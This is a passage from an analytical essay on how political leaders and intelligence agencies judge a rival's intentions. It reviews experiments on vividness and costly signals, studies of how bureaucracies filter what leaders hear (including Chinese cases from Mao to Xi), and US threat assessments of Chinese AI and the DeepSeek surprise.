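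A president who has met an adversary and also has a table of missile numbers is in a similar position. But the speakers gave reasons for liking or disliking a course, which an average rating doesn't include. Their listeners may have been responding to this extra information, and might have responded just as much if they had read it in a dull typed report.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's review *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) found little sign that vivid messages were generally more persuasive. Concrete language and pictures usually made no difference. The main exception was that a story about one person was often more persuasive than statistics about many, though even this might only show that people are bad at using statistics. However, a meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) found that statistics were on average more persuasive than anecdotes. Anecdotes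 did better when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe or affected them personally.

If vividness has little effect on average, showing that a leader had a vivid experience and later changed their mind is not enough to support the subjective credibility hypothesis. The hypothesis also needs an account of when vividness matters, and the research suggests two possibilities. Freling's work suggests that it matters when people are emotionally engaged, as leaders presumably are at a summit between nuclear powers. Taylor and Thompson noted that experiments usually give people one message and make them attend to it. Vividness may matter more when messages compete for attention, as they do for a president. Either possibility would reconcile the hypothesis with a small average effect, but neither study tested them on people judging a foreign government.

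The hypothesis could also hold without its claim about vividness, since its claims about prior beliefs and personal theories don't depend on it. A meeting can also give leaders new information as well as present old information vividly. They can ask questions, hear private promises and watch how the other side reacts to a proposal. A leader who gives weight to this information may be reasoning sensibly.

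### Whether costly signals work

The experiment closest to Yarhi-Milo's archival work used real politicians. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed the Israeli public and members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. It tested the two classic kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs, and found that both affected how leaders and the public judged a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm in a dispute.

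That counts in favour of the behavior thesis, and against any reading of the archives that says politicians simply ignore costly signals. But the legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general attitudes to foreign policy explained the differences, while their military and political experience did not. This fits the subjective credibility hypothesis much better. It also suggests that a veteran politician may not read signals more accurately, or even differently, than a newcomer with the same outlook.

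The Knesset has only 120 seats, so any sample of its members will be small and comparisons between groups within it will be imprecise. Resolve is also a narrower subject than the one Yarhi-Milo studies, since a country can be determined to win one dispute without wanting to overturn the international order.

Quek tested all four of his types of costly signal in experiments and found that each could make a sender more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, could do so even when they were low. That is encouraging for governments that want to reassure a rival with low-cost signals. But Quek describes the wider evidence on costly signals as mixed, and he notes the practical puzzle that policymakers who send such signals rarely mention the logic of sinking costs. If they don't think in those terms when sending signals, they may not do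 so when receiving them either.

### How hawks and doves read the same concession

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used the deal in two survey experiments on the American public to test who would find a costly signal reassuring. The signals mostly reassured the people who needed reassurance least, and they pushed Americans further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept information that suits one's existing beliefs and find fault with information that does not.

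Yarhi-Milo predicted much the same of leaders, and Weinberger's refusal to be impressed by Gorbachev fits that prediction. But polarisation alone does not prove bias, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a hawk thinks there is a 10% chance that Iran's intentions are peaceful, and a dove thinks there is a 60% chance. Both believe that a peaceful Iran would be three times as likely as a hostile one to sign the deal. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, each multiplies their odds by three:

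*new odds = old odds × (chance that a peaceful Iran signs ÷ chance that a hostile Iran signs).*

| | Hawk | Dove | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| After the deal | 25% | 82% | 57 points |
| After two more signals of equal strength | 75% | 98% | 23 points |

The dove's view shifts more than the hawk's after the first signal, so the gap between them widens even though both have reasoned perfectly. The gap closes only as more signals arrive. But if the hawk thinks a hostile Iran would have been just as likely to sign, because it wanted the sanctions lifted, the ratio is one and the hawk should not change his view at all, however many such deals Iran signs.

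To show bias, an experimenter has to find out how likely people thought a hostile state was to send the signal, ideally before it was sent. If hawks decide only afterwards that a concession was easy to make, they are probably protecting their beliefs. Whether the hawks are biased may not matter much to a government trying to reassure a rival, because either way it has given something up and persuaded mainly the officials who were already least worried.

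### Judging sincerity in person

Todd Hall and Yarhi-Milo's *The Personal Touch* (2012) is the main study of how leaders use meetings to judge sincerity. Its evidence comes from historical cases rather than experiments, so, as with archival evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of a meeting from everything else that was happening. Yarhi-Milo also draws on work in psychology and political science finding that emotional responses to face-to-face meetings affect how certain people are of their beliefs. Greater certainty does not make those beliefs more accurate, though, and Chamberlain was confident but wrong when he came home from Germany.

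Psychologists have often tested how accurately people judge others, usually by asking them whether someone is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 judges in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. They also tended to think that people they were interacting with were honest.

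These figures imply that an impression of sincerity is worth very little. Imagine a leader who thinks it equally likely that a rival is sincere or lying, and who comes away from a meeting believing the rival. A sincere rival would make that impression 61% of the time and a liar 53% of the time, so the chance that the rival is sincere should rise from 50% to

*0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.53) ≈ 54%.*

Chamberlain revised his opinion by rather more than that.

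Leaders at summits might detect lies better or worse than the subjects of these experiments, who were often judging strangers telling minor lies in short recordings. Reagan spent many hours with Gorbachev over four summits and could check what he said against what he later did, which is a much better method than studying his face. But heads of government have usually had years of practice at seeming sincere, and their staff prepare them for the meeting. We would need good evidence to conclude that leaders do much better than 54%, and their own confidence is not enough.

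Leaders also form impressions of whether a rival is sane. In September 1938, the month he decided that Hitler would keep his word, Chamberlain complained that millions of lives were in the hands of one man who was "half mad". The economist Thomas Schelling famously argued that looking irrational could be an advantage, because others would believe a madman's threats. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, argues instead that leaders who seem mad are more likely to attract threats or force and do worse in negotiations. He also objects to treating madness as a single quality, since a leader can seem erratic, deluded or merely incompetent.

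Campbell-Seremetis used surveys that included pairs of leader profiles with varying traits to study where such impressions come from. This method is good at isolating which facts about a leader affect people's judgments, but it cannot show how much meeting the leader in person would add.

### From survey subjects to heads of government

When researchers gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, the politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment as other people, and were more likely to stick with a failing course because of what they had already put into it. It is therefore reasonable to take experiments on the public seriously as evidence about leaders. The result gives weaker support for applying those experiments to a particular leader, because an average is a poor guide to how Xi Jinping or an American president will react, and the Knesset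 study found that leaders vary.

Experiments can show that a way of thinking exists and is common, but researchers still need archives to judge whether it drove a particular decision. They cannot randomly assign presidents to attend a summit or stay home, and a survey cannot reproduce months of briefings, advisers who disagree, or the knowledge that a mistake could start a war.

The experiments described here also do not test half of the selective attention thesis, because none of them compared political leaders with intelligence analysts. They were not about AI either. A direct test might give officials from both groups the same file on a Chinese AI programme, adding an account of a frank conversation with a Chinese minister to some copies and a table of chip counts to others. If Yarhi-Milo is right, the conversation should influence the politicians more than the analysts, and the table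 should do the reverse. Even then, the difference could arise because intelligence work teaches people to trust numbers, or because people who already trust numbers are more likely to go into intelligence.

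## Studies of how organisations shape what leaders hear

Unlike subjects in an experiment, who see the evidence directly, leaders mostly see what other people have collected, interpreted and decided to pass on. A president might disregard missile counts because they are dull, as Yarhi-Milo's account of vividness suggests, or might never see them because an adviser left them out of the briefing. Political scientists who study bureaucracies have tried to find out what advisers tell leaders and what information never reaches them.

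### From collection to belief

Information about a rival usually passes through five steps before it changes a leader's mind. First, officials decide what to collect. Satellites and agents are scarce, and an agency that has spent decades watching missile silos will have good records on silos and few sources in AI laboratories. Analysts then turn the raw reports into a judgement, relying on what they know how to measure. Next, agencies comment on each other's drafts, which can expose mistakes but can also weaken a sharp judgement until every agency will accept it. Someone then chooses a few items out of many to brief to the leader, and finally the leader has to listen.

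Small losses at each step add up. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, independently of the others, it gets through all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps also affect each other, since analysts who expect a leader to ignore a report may not write it.

### What departments tell presidents

Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers, studied the briefing step in *Informing the Leader* (2022). He collected 5,404 statements of private advice that 176 people gave to presidents from Eisenhower to Carter, in 61 crises in which the president considered using force. The statements come from memos to the president and records of meetings he attended.

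Schub sorted 475 passages by hand into military and political ones. Military passages were about the adversary's forces, including their quality and location. Political passages were about the adversary's internal divisions, its resolve, or the difficulty of turning a battlefield victory into a settlement. He used these passages to train a program that classified the rest, and in tests its classifications matched his 88% of the time. To measure uncertainty, he counted words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

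The State Department was about 60% more likely than other agencies to give mainly political advice. When Schub compared agencies within the same crisis, that difference was no longer statistically significant, although a difference remained on a finer measure of political content. The contrast was clearer with the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who gave mainly political advice in 21% of cases. State was more than twice as likely to do so. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, for example, defence officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while diplomats discussed how Moscow and Pyongyang would react.

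Diplomats also sounded slightly less sure of themselves. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6% of their advice and 5.0% of everyone else's. The gap was wider when Schub compared diplomats talking about politics with defence officials talking about weapons. He thinks this is mainly because an adversary's politics are harder to observe than its forces.

Schub found little sign that the policies officials recommended depended on their department, despite the old Washington saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit. The civilian leaders of State and Defense took much the same position in nearly half of the crises. Defense's leaders were more aggressive in 30%, and State's in 25%.

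These results support Yarhi-Milo's idea that organisations report what they know best, and extend it to organisations whose expertise is not military. They also suggest a more mundane explanation for some of her findings about leaders. Vance and Shultz ran the State Department, so they may have judged Moscow by its political behaviour because their staff wrote about that. But Weinberger ran the Pentagon and judged Gorbachev by his ideology, which is hard to attribute to the Pentagon's reports. Schub's study cannot settle this, because he measured what advisers said, not what presidents came to believe. He also placed the CIA between the diplomatic and military extremes, so his main comparison is between departments, not between leaders and intelligence agencies.

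For *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2025), Don Casler presented hypothetical crises to more than 250 US national security officials and analysed older surveys of elites. He argues that diplomats think of their own country's credibility in terms of reputation, and military officials in terms of capabilities. On this account, if a rival tests an ally, diplomats will worry about what other countries would learn from a retreat, and military officers will worry about whether their country has the forces to carry out a threat.

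Casler found that an official's organisation affects when that official wants to fight for credibility. This seems to contradict Schub, but both could be right if diplomats and soldiers want to fight in different crises and the differences cancel out on average. Casler could not assign people to careers at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses to become a diplomat or a soldier. The officials he studied were deciding what the United States should do, not judging what a rival intended. If they judge rivals in the same way, American diplomats would look for broken Chinese promises and officers would look at Chinese forces, but the experiment did not test that.

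### How advisory systems lead to miscalculation

Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) describes three main systems of rules that connect leaders with their diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. In an integrated system, these officials take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and challenge each other's reports. In a siloed system, each bureaucracy reports to the leader but knows little about what the others report, so nobody catches its errors or self-serving claims. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts most officials out. They then have little reason to look hard for information, and those who still write reports try to guess what the leader already thinks.

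Leaders may choose a worse system because well-informed officials can leak, oppose them in public or, in some countries, organise a coup. Jost expects that leaders who fear their officials will abandon integration, and will tend to choose a fragmented system if their main concerns are at home or a siloed one if foreign threats mean they still need advice.

Jost tested this on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. An earlier version of the data, which he built for his dissertation, *Decision by Design* (2018), covered 857 advisory and coordinating bodies and 5,339 leaders and senior officials. In the book, he calculates that states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the crises they started since the Second World War. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start a crisis and then fail to achieve their goals. Mastro, reviewing the book in *Uncertainty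 and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), considers its biggest statistical contribution to be the finding that a country's institutions predict crisis outcomes better than whether it is a democracy.

Leaders choose their institutions, however, so the correlation could have another cause. A leader who fears his generals may start foolish crises for reasons unrelated to the quality of his briefings. A failed crisis isn't always a miscalculation either, since a sensible gamble can still lose. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost accepted that a single outcome is weak evidence of a decision's quality and argued for looking at patterns over time.

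Jost's American example is Lyndon Johnson, who cared most about passing domestic laws and thought the bureaucracy would use leaks to damage him. Johnson said National Security Council meetings leaked "like a sieve", and moved the important discussions to a small Tuesday lunch. In 1964 several officials, including George Ball and Allen Whiting at the State Department, had serious doubts about escalating in Vietnam. Jost says Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, kept experts' memos from reaching the president. The government had experts on Vietnam, but Johnson heard little from them before he escalated in 1965.

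### Chinese leaders from Mao to Xi

Unlike Yarhi-Milo, who studied no Chinese cases, Jost studied several, and they are the best available evidence on whether organisations also filter what leaders hear in Beijing.

| Period | System | Crisis | Information reaching the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, 1949–62 | Integrated | Fear of a Nationalist invasion, 1962 | Wide-ranging, including diplomats' reports |
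| Mao, from about 1963 | Fragmented | Border conflict with the Soviet Union, 1969 | Narrow, and shaped by fear |
| Deng, late 1970s | Fragmented | Invasion of Vietnam, 1979 | Incomplete |
| Deng's successors | Siloed | Collision with an American aircraft, 2001 | Inaccurate and unchallenged |

In the spring of 1962, four years after the start of the Great Leap Forward, China's economy was in ruins. Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had fled to Taiwan, thought this might be his last chance to retake the mainland. Chinese intelligence noticed his preparations early. Mao took the threat seriously, but he let diplomats and officers discuss it fairly candidly. Foreign Ministry officials suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, in which case Washington could restrain him.

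China publicly mobilised its army and asked the Americans about their plans through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. Kennedy personally approved the reply, which made clear that Washington was not backing an invasion. Jost traced the Chinese cable that reported the reply. Its distribution list included Mao, the senior members of the Politburo, the intelligence agency and the military commission. Wang Bingnan, the diplomat who received the message, later wrote that it strongly influenced Mao, who held back from using force.

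A private assurance persuaded Mao, which fits Yarhi-Milo's claim that leaders look beyond military power. But Mao had not met Kennedy, and the assurance reached him through ordinary diplomatic channels. An organisation can evidently bring a leader information about intentions if the leader is willing to receive it.

Mao worried that the party would lose its revolutionary spirit after his death, and in late 1962 he began attacking officials he thought lacked it. He made decisions in smaller groups, and by 1969 the Cultural Revolution had destroyed most of his remaining connections to the foreign policy bureaucracy. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 convinced him that Moscow might attack China next, and that striking first would make it back down.

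Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force on the border in March 1969. The Soviets escalated there, opened a second front in the west by August and were making veiled nuclear threats by the autumn. Jost found no sign in Soviet records from before March that Moscow was about to take military action, so he thinks Mao caused the very escalation that Mao had feared. Some Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but nothing in the system encouraged them to tell Mao.

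Mao led China in both 1962 and 1969, so a difference between two leaders' personalities cannot explain the result. But Mao had changed by 1969, as had the adversary and the range of opinions that people in China could safely express. Jost also relies heavily on a chronicle of Mao's daily activities that the party's archives published. It includes private meetings, but the party chose what to print.

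Deng Xiaoping inherited the fragmented system and was still consolidating his power when he decided to invade Vietnam. He wanted to punish it for invading Cambodia and moving closer to the Soviet Union. China had defeated India quickly in 1962, and he expected another short demonstration of strength. Instead, the Chinese army advanced slowly and suffered heavy casualties, and the Vietnamese concluded that they had taught China a lesson. According to *China after Mao* (Jost, 2024), officials had been too afraid to tell their leaders the truth, so the information Deng received was incomplete.

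The timing does not fully fit this explanation. Jost told ChinaTalk that Deng probably learned about the army's poor condition in January 1979, before the invasion, from people who would speak only informally. By then Deng had committed himself to invading, and he went ahead. Carter also urged him in person that month not to invade, and suggested moving troops to the border instead. Better advice might have stopped Deng if it had come in the autumn.

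Other scholars think Deng had domestic motives. Xiaoming Zhang suggests that he wanted to expose the army's weaknesses so that he could reform it. Joseph Torigian suggests that forcing through an unpopular war showed that Deng was in charge. Jost replies that the main evidence for the reform motive is a defensive speech from near the end of the war, and that a leader seeking prestige would have taken an enormous risk by planning the war himself.

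In the 1980s Chinese leaders rebuilt the channels through which bureaucracies reported to them, but not the channels between bureaucracies. Jost illustrates the result with the crisis of April 2001, when an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The collision killed the Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew for eleven days. Jost argues that Chinese leaders received inaccurate information because the system discouraged officials from challenging each other's reports. Many outside analysts believed that the military controlled what the leadership knew about the cause of the collision.

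The Foreign Ministry filtered information too. In *Eleven Days Part I*, The Wire China's oral history of the crisis, the American ambassador recalled a warning from an official who was something like President Jiang Zemin's chief of staff. The official said the ministry would not always present the ambassador's views to Jiang as the ambassador would want, and he suggested two people to contact instead.

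In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost (2023) examined China's security crises from 1949 to 2012 and concluded that institutions help explain most of its miscalculations. Chinese institutions therefore seem to filter what leaders hear. But in most of these crises, leaders had to decide within weeks or months whether to use force. Judging what another country will do with a technology over ten years is a different task, and officials have more time to correct a mistake.

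The cases also provide little evidence about Xi Jinping, who came to power in late 2012. Jost thinks Xi inherited a siloed system, mainly because the military and the civilian bureaucracy report to him separately, and that Xi has tightened his control of the military without connecting the two. Xi has also dismissed ministers, which may frighten others into silence. But the reports of officials being afraid to speak come mostly from low levels, and Jost says nobody outside knows whether the same fear affects those who deal with Xi directly. In *The Bad Advice Plaguing Beijing's Foreign Policy* (2023), Jost argued that Xi would probably not have approved that year's balloon flight over the United States if he had known the consequences. This is a reasonable guess, but Jost is inferring what Xi knew from how badly the flight turned out.

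Jost told ChinaTalk that speaking to Xi directly may be one of the few ways to change his mind, because export controls and military demonstrations reach him only through a bureaucracy that may distort them. Carter's failure with Deng is a reason for caution about this approach. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) found that the sender's own officials can also distort a message, as in India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965.

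### How leaders influence what agencies report

Leaders also affect what their agencies write, which makes it harder to separate the two groups' judgements as neatly as Yarhi-Milo does.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who also advised the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) that leaders and intelligence analysts would quarrel even if everyone were honest and competent. Leaders need confidence to win support for a policy and stick to it, but analysts mostly bring them doubts. Leaders also like to believe that every consideration supports the policy they have chosen. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq tended to think both that Saddam Hussein was very dangerous and that removing him would be easy, although neither belief implies the other. An analyst who questions one of these beliefs therefore seems to be attacking the whole policy. Timing makes this worse,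 because early warnings are vague, and by the time the evidence is solid the leader may have committed to a course, as Deng had.

Vividness matters little in this account, since a leader would resent a gripping report that undermined the policy and welcome a dull table that supported it. Shultz's distrust of the CIA fits Jervis's explanation about as well as it fits Yarhi-Milo's, because the agency's pessimism threatened Shultz's diplomacy.

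In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argues that leaders are most likely to press intelligence agencies for a convenient answer once they have publicly committed to a policy that faces serious opposition at home. Intelligence agencies have a reputation for independence and secret knowledge, so their support is valuable and their dissent embarrassing. In 1967, when President Johnson was telling Americans that the war in Vietnam was going well, CIA analysts believed that communist forces were far larger than the military's figure of roughly 300,000. Richard Helms, the CIA director, gave way and accepted the military's approach to the count.

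Two years later, the pressure was about Soviet intentions. Richard Nixon wanted Congress to fund a missile defence system, and his secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, said the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. In a draft national estimate, analysts judged this unlikely. Helms deleted the paragraph after Laird's office objected, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a footnote.

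A published estimate may therefore not show what analysts believed, and Yarhi-Milo's evidence about agencies comes largely from published estimates. Pressure from the president cannot explain her Reagan case, because the agencies stayed suspicious of Moscow while he became friendlier. But pressure might have come from someone else. At Robert Gates's confirmation hearings in 1991, former analysts accused him of slanting work on the Soviet Union to suit William Casey, the CIA's director until early 1987. Gates denied it.

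People can also easily blame too much on pressure. Rovner thinks pressure made American and British assessments of Iraq's weapons more certain than the evidence justified. Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), put more weight on assumptions that analysts found plausible regardless of pressure, and noted that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had also believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

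### Ignored, or never received

A leader whose view of a rival owes little to the agencies' indicators may have seen them and set them aside, as Yarhi-Milo's account implies, or may never have received them, as in Jost's fragmented systems. Mastro, citing Yarhi-Milo's work, points out that leaders can also miscalculate in ways Jost doesn't identify, since they can receive accurate intelligence and still misjudge a rival because of their own biases. She also thinks Jost treats what officials know as clearer and more complete than it usually is.

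Both things happen. Shultz knew what the estimates said and distrusted them, while Mao in 1969 seems never to have heard his diplomats' doubts. Where the explanation is uncertain, several kinds of record would help:

| Evidence | If the leader ignored the indicators | If the leader never received them |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution lists and briefing papers | The report reached the leader | It stopped at a lower level |
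| Minutes and notes in the margin | The leader gives reasons for rejecting it | The leader never mentions it |
| Successive drafts | The warning survives to the final version | Officials soften or remove it |
| A change in who briefs the leader, with the rival behaving as before | The leader's view stays the same | The leader's view changes |

The last test is the most informative, because a name on a distribution list doesn't prove that anyone read the report. But a leader often changes advisers because he has already changed his mind, so the briefings would have to change before his views do, ideally for an unrelated reason such as an adviser's illness or retirement.

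Officials may also stop sending a kind of report because the leader ignored earlier ones. The archive would then show that he never received the later reports, even though his own lack of interest was the cause. A historian would need the earlier reports and records of his reactions to discover this. Few such records are public for recent events, which is one reason it is hard to establish who in Washington had warning of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model startled investors in January 2025.

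## What American intelligence publishes about Chinese AI

The classified reports on Chinese AI may stay secret for decades. Until they are released, the best evidence of how American agencies reason about it is the Annual Threat Assessment, which a December 2020 law requires them to give Congress every year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, publishes an unclassified version. It gives the agencies' joint view, like the National Intelligence Estimates that Yarhi-Milo read, but it is much shorter and covers the whole world. ODNI also knows that foreign governments and American voters will read it.

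Under Yarhi-Milo's organizational expertise hypothesis, the analysts who write such documents should infer what China intends to do with AI from whatever they have most practice measuring. If they rely mostly on Chinese plans and speeches instead, that would be some evidence against the hypothesis.

### Three threat assessments

ODNI's three most recent threat assessments all describe China as a determined competitor in AI, but the evidence they give changes from year to year. The table compares the passages on technology and the Chinese military in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* with the AI section of the 2026 edition.

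| Indicator | February 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | A state-owned company's plan to put at least $13.7 billion into AI and other new industries | Hundreds of billions of dollars of state money for AI and other priority technologies | Government funding, with no figure |
| Talent and data | Recruitment of talent, for technology in general | The same | A "sizeable talent pool" and "extensive datasets" |
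| Companies and models | World leaders in voice and image recognition and in surveillance | The same, plus a boom in generative AI with many new models | None |
| Adoption | Smart cities, surveillance, healthcare, drug discovery | Smart cities, surveillance, healthcare, science | "At scale", in China and abroad |
| Military use | Research on missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems | Intelligent weapons, and probable plans to use language models for deception and fake news | No Chinese examples |
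| China's aim | To become a science and technology superpower | To displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | To displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 |

Most of the indicators concern capabilities, but few are military and hardly any include a number. By 2026 the AI section had only two sentences specifically about China. The first calls China "the most capable competitor" and gives the 2030 aim. The second lists talent, data, funding and foreign partnerships as the ways China is spreading AI.

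Analysts gave far more figures on other subjects. The 2026 assessment projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It put al-Qaeda's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000, and counted 42 Russian icebreakers, eight of them nuclear-powered. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, repeated both missile figures when she presented the assessment to the Senate in an ODNI statement (2026), but she gave no figures for Chinese AI.

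The agencies may have left out a figure because they had none they all accepted, or because they thought readers of a short public document did not need one. Secrecy does not explain the omission very well, since estimates of foreign missile forces are sensitive too, and private groups publish figures for Chinese chips and data centres. A classified version could still contain many figures.

In 2024, intelligence analysts expected China to make 40% of the world's 28-nanometre chips by 2025, "judging from the number of new factories" due to open. They were counting factories in the way Yarhi-Milo describes analysts counting tank divisions. But chips of that generation go into cars, appliances and weapons, and are far too old to train a leading AI model.

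### How the assessments infer China's aims

The most specific claim about Chinese intentions is that China aims to displace the United States by 2030. In the 2025 assessment, analysts wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to do so, a phrase the intelligence community's writing standard reserves for judgements with at least a 95% chance of being right. A year later, they stated the aim without qualification.

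The analysts did not explain where the date came from, but it matches a 2017 plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If that plan is the source, the analysts took China's aim from a public document and used talent, data and funding to explain how China was pursuing it. Nothing in these passages suggests that they worked out the aim by measuring Chinese AI.

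That counts against the hypothesis. It looks more like the military doctrine thesis from Yarhi-Milo's book, except that the doctrine here is an industrial plan. The AI passages also contain little evidence of what China intends to do with a lead in AI, which it could want in order to sell software, deter an attack or conquer Taiwan.

American analysts write about nuclear weapons differently. In its 2024 assessment, ODNI wrote that China had probably finished more than 300 new missile silos, and predicted that as the force grew, Beijing's confidence in its deterrent would probably "bolster the PRC's resolve and intensify conventional conflicts". Stansfield Turner reasoned the same way about Soviet missiles in 1979. So the hypothesis fits what the agencies write about nuclear weapons, where they have decades of practice, but it fits poorly with what they write about AI, where they have much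 less.

One could still defend Yarhi-Milo's hypothesis by arguing that analysts rely on published plans when they have nothing they are used to counting. This is plausible, but the hypothesis does not cover that situation, so the AI passages cannot confirm it.

In military matters, the agencies don't always assume that a stronger China will be more aggressive either. In her March 2026 statement for ODNI, Gabbard said China was building the ability to seize Taiwan by force if necessary, but that the agencies judged Beijing would probably try to create the conditions for peaceful reunification.

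In the 2026 AI section, analysts wrote that America's lead in AI was driving other powers to build competitive industries of their own. In the section on space, they warned that improvements to American satellites would create a "security dilemma" for competitors. They did not use that term for AI, but their account of why other countries are investing in it is similar. On this view, some of China's effort is a response to American strength, which is a more sympathetic explanation than a plan to displace the United States.

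Politics may also have influenced these documents. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the three assessments and found AI far more prominent in the latest one. But the latest one barely mentioned AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. In the meantime, the Trump administration had dismantled several government efforts against misinformation. Gabbard told the Senate that the 2026 assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, which put threats to the homeland first.

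In her opening statement to the House committee (2026), Gabbard said she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her own opinions. That can be true even if someone else decided which subjects to cover, because the analysts may still have written every judgement freely. An indicator's disappearance from one year to the next is therefore poor evidence that analysts stopped using it.

### DeepSeek as a test of warning

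DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's o1, and the company claimed to have developed its models at much lower cost than American laboratories. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article from early 2025, argues that intelligence analysts could have anticipated this.

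Much of the evidence was public. Chinese media had been publishing admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, the year it was founded. They reported that it was pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, and that it had a "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing power. In May 2024 DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies, and in November the company released a preview of R1.

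Some people outside government had noticed DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had written about it several times, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder that November. Even some Pentagon employees had tried the chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, according to reports cited by The Cipher Brief.

Still, someone compiled this list after DeepSeek became famous. Plenty of Chinese start-ups had flattering press coverage and subsidies from an ambitious city. An office of 1,950 square metres holds perhaps two hundred people, which would hardly have alarmed anyone at the time. To show that analysts should have picked out DeepSeek, we would need to know how many other companies looked equally promising in 2023 and failed. The models were better evidence than the profiles, because anyone with the right skills could download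 and test them.

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief says this suggests that the agencies had not got beyond initial research and had given no proper warning, though it acknowledges that most of the agencies' work is classified.

The inference is weaker than it seems. Suppose that officials who had received no warning would profess surprise 90% of the time. Officials who had received one might do so 60% of the time, because they had not read it, had not believed it, or did not want to explain why they had done nothing. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that there was no warning at

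*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.*

The numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar result as long as warned officials often have reasons to look surprised.

A remark by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, is better evidence. In July 2025 The Washington Times (2025) paraphrased him as saying that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. He was not necessarily talking about DeepSeek, and he belonged to a new leadership that wanted to change the agency, so he had a reason to criticise what came before. But he was in a position to know, and agencies do not usually volunteer admissions of failure.

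The Cipher Brief likewise claims that most collection and analysis was still devoted to traditional security threats. If so, this fits Yarhi-Milo's account of agencies that put their effort into military forces. The 2025 assessment, published two months after R1, fits it too. Its section on China names an aircraft carrier, a ballistic missile and a rocket launcher. On AI, it mentions "a large number of PRC-developed models" but does not name any of them, not even DeepSeek's.

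The habit of counting weapons is a doubtful explanation, because people without that habit were surprised too. The Washington Times reported that DeepSeek had surprised OpenAI and that American companies also failed to anticipate later Chinese advances. OpenAI's researchers had strong commercial reasons to follow foreign competitors and could judge a technical paper. If they missed DeepSeek, an intelligence agency could have missed it for the same reasons, such as an assumption that Chinese laboratories could only imitate American ones.

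A more basic problem is that Yarhi-Milo's hypothesis is about how agencies infer a rival's intentions, but predicting that a start-up will release an excellent model requires judging its capabilities. The DeepSeek case therefore tests only the hypothesis's starting point, that agencies collect most on military subjects, and it modestly supports that. It doesn't show whether analysts expected the model and wrote a report that nobody outside government has read, or how they would have interpreted the model if they had expected it. Collection priorities and draft reports from before January 2025 would settle both questions.

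Ellis also told The Washington Times that John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, wanted the agency to return to aggressive operations and stealing secrets. That might help with a laboratory that hides its work, but it would have made little difference with DeepSeek, which published its models and described its methods in papers. In 2024 there was a shortage of people who would read those papers and could tell a senior official why they mattered.

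### The organisations that measure Chinese AI

A president who wanted to know how good Chinese AI is could ask several parts of the government, and each would measure something different.

The CIA recruits human sources and writes analysis. In 2021 it created one mission centre for China and another for technology and other transnational subjects, so both have an interest in Chinese AI laboratories. According to the Washington Times, the groups following progress towards artificial general intelligence include the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, its research arm CIA Labs, and In-Q-Tel, which invests in companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, but whatever it has learned about Chinese laboratories this way is secret.

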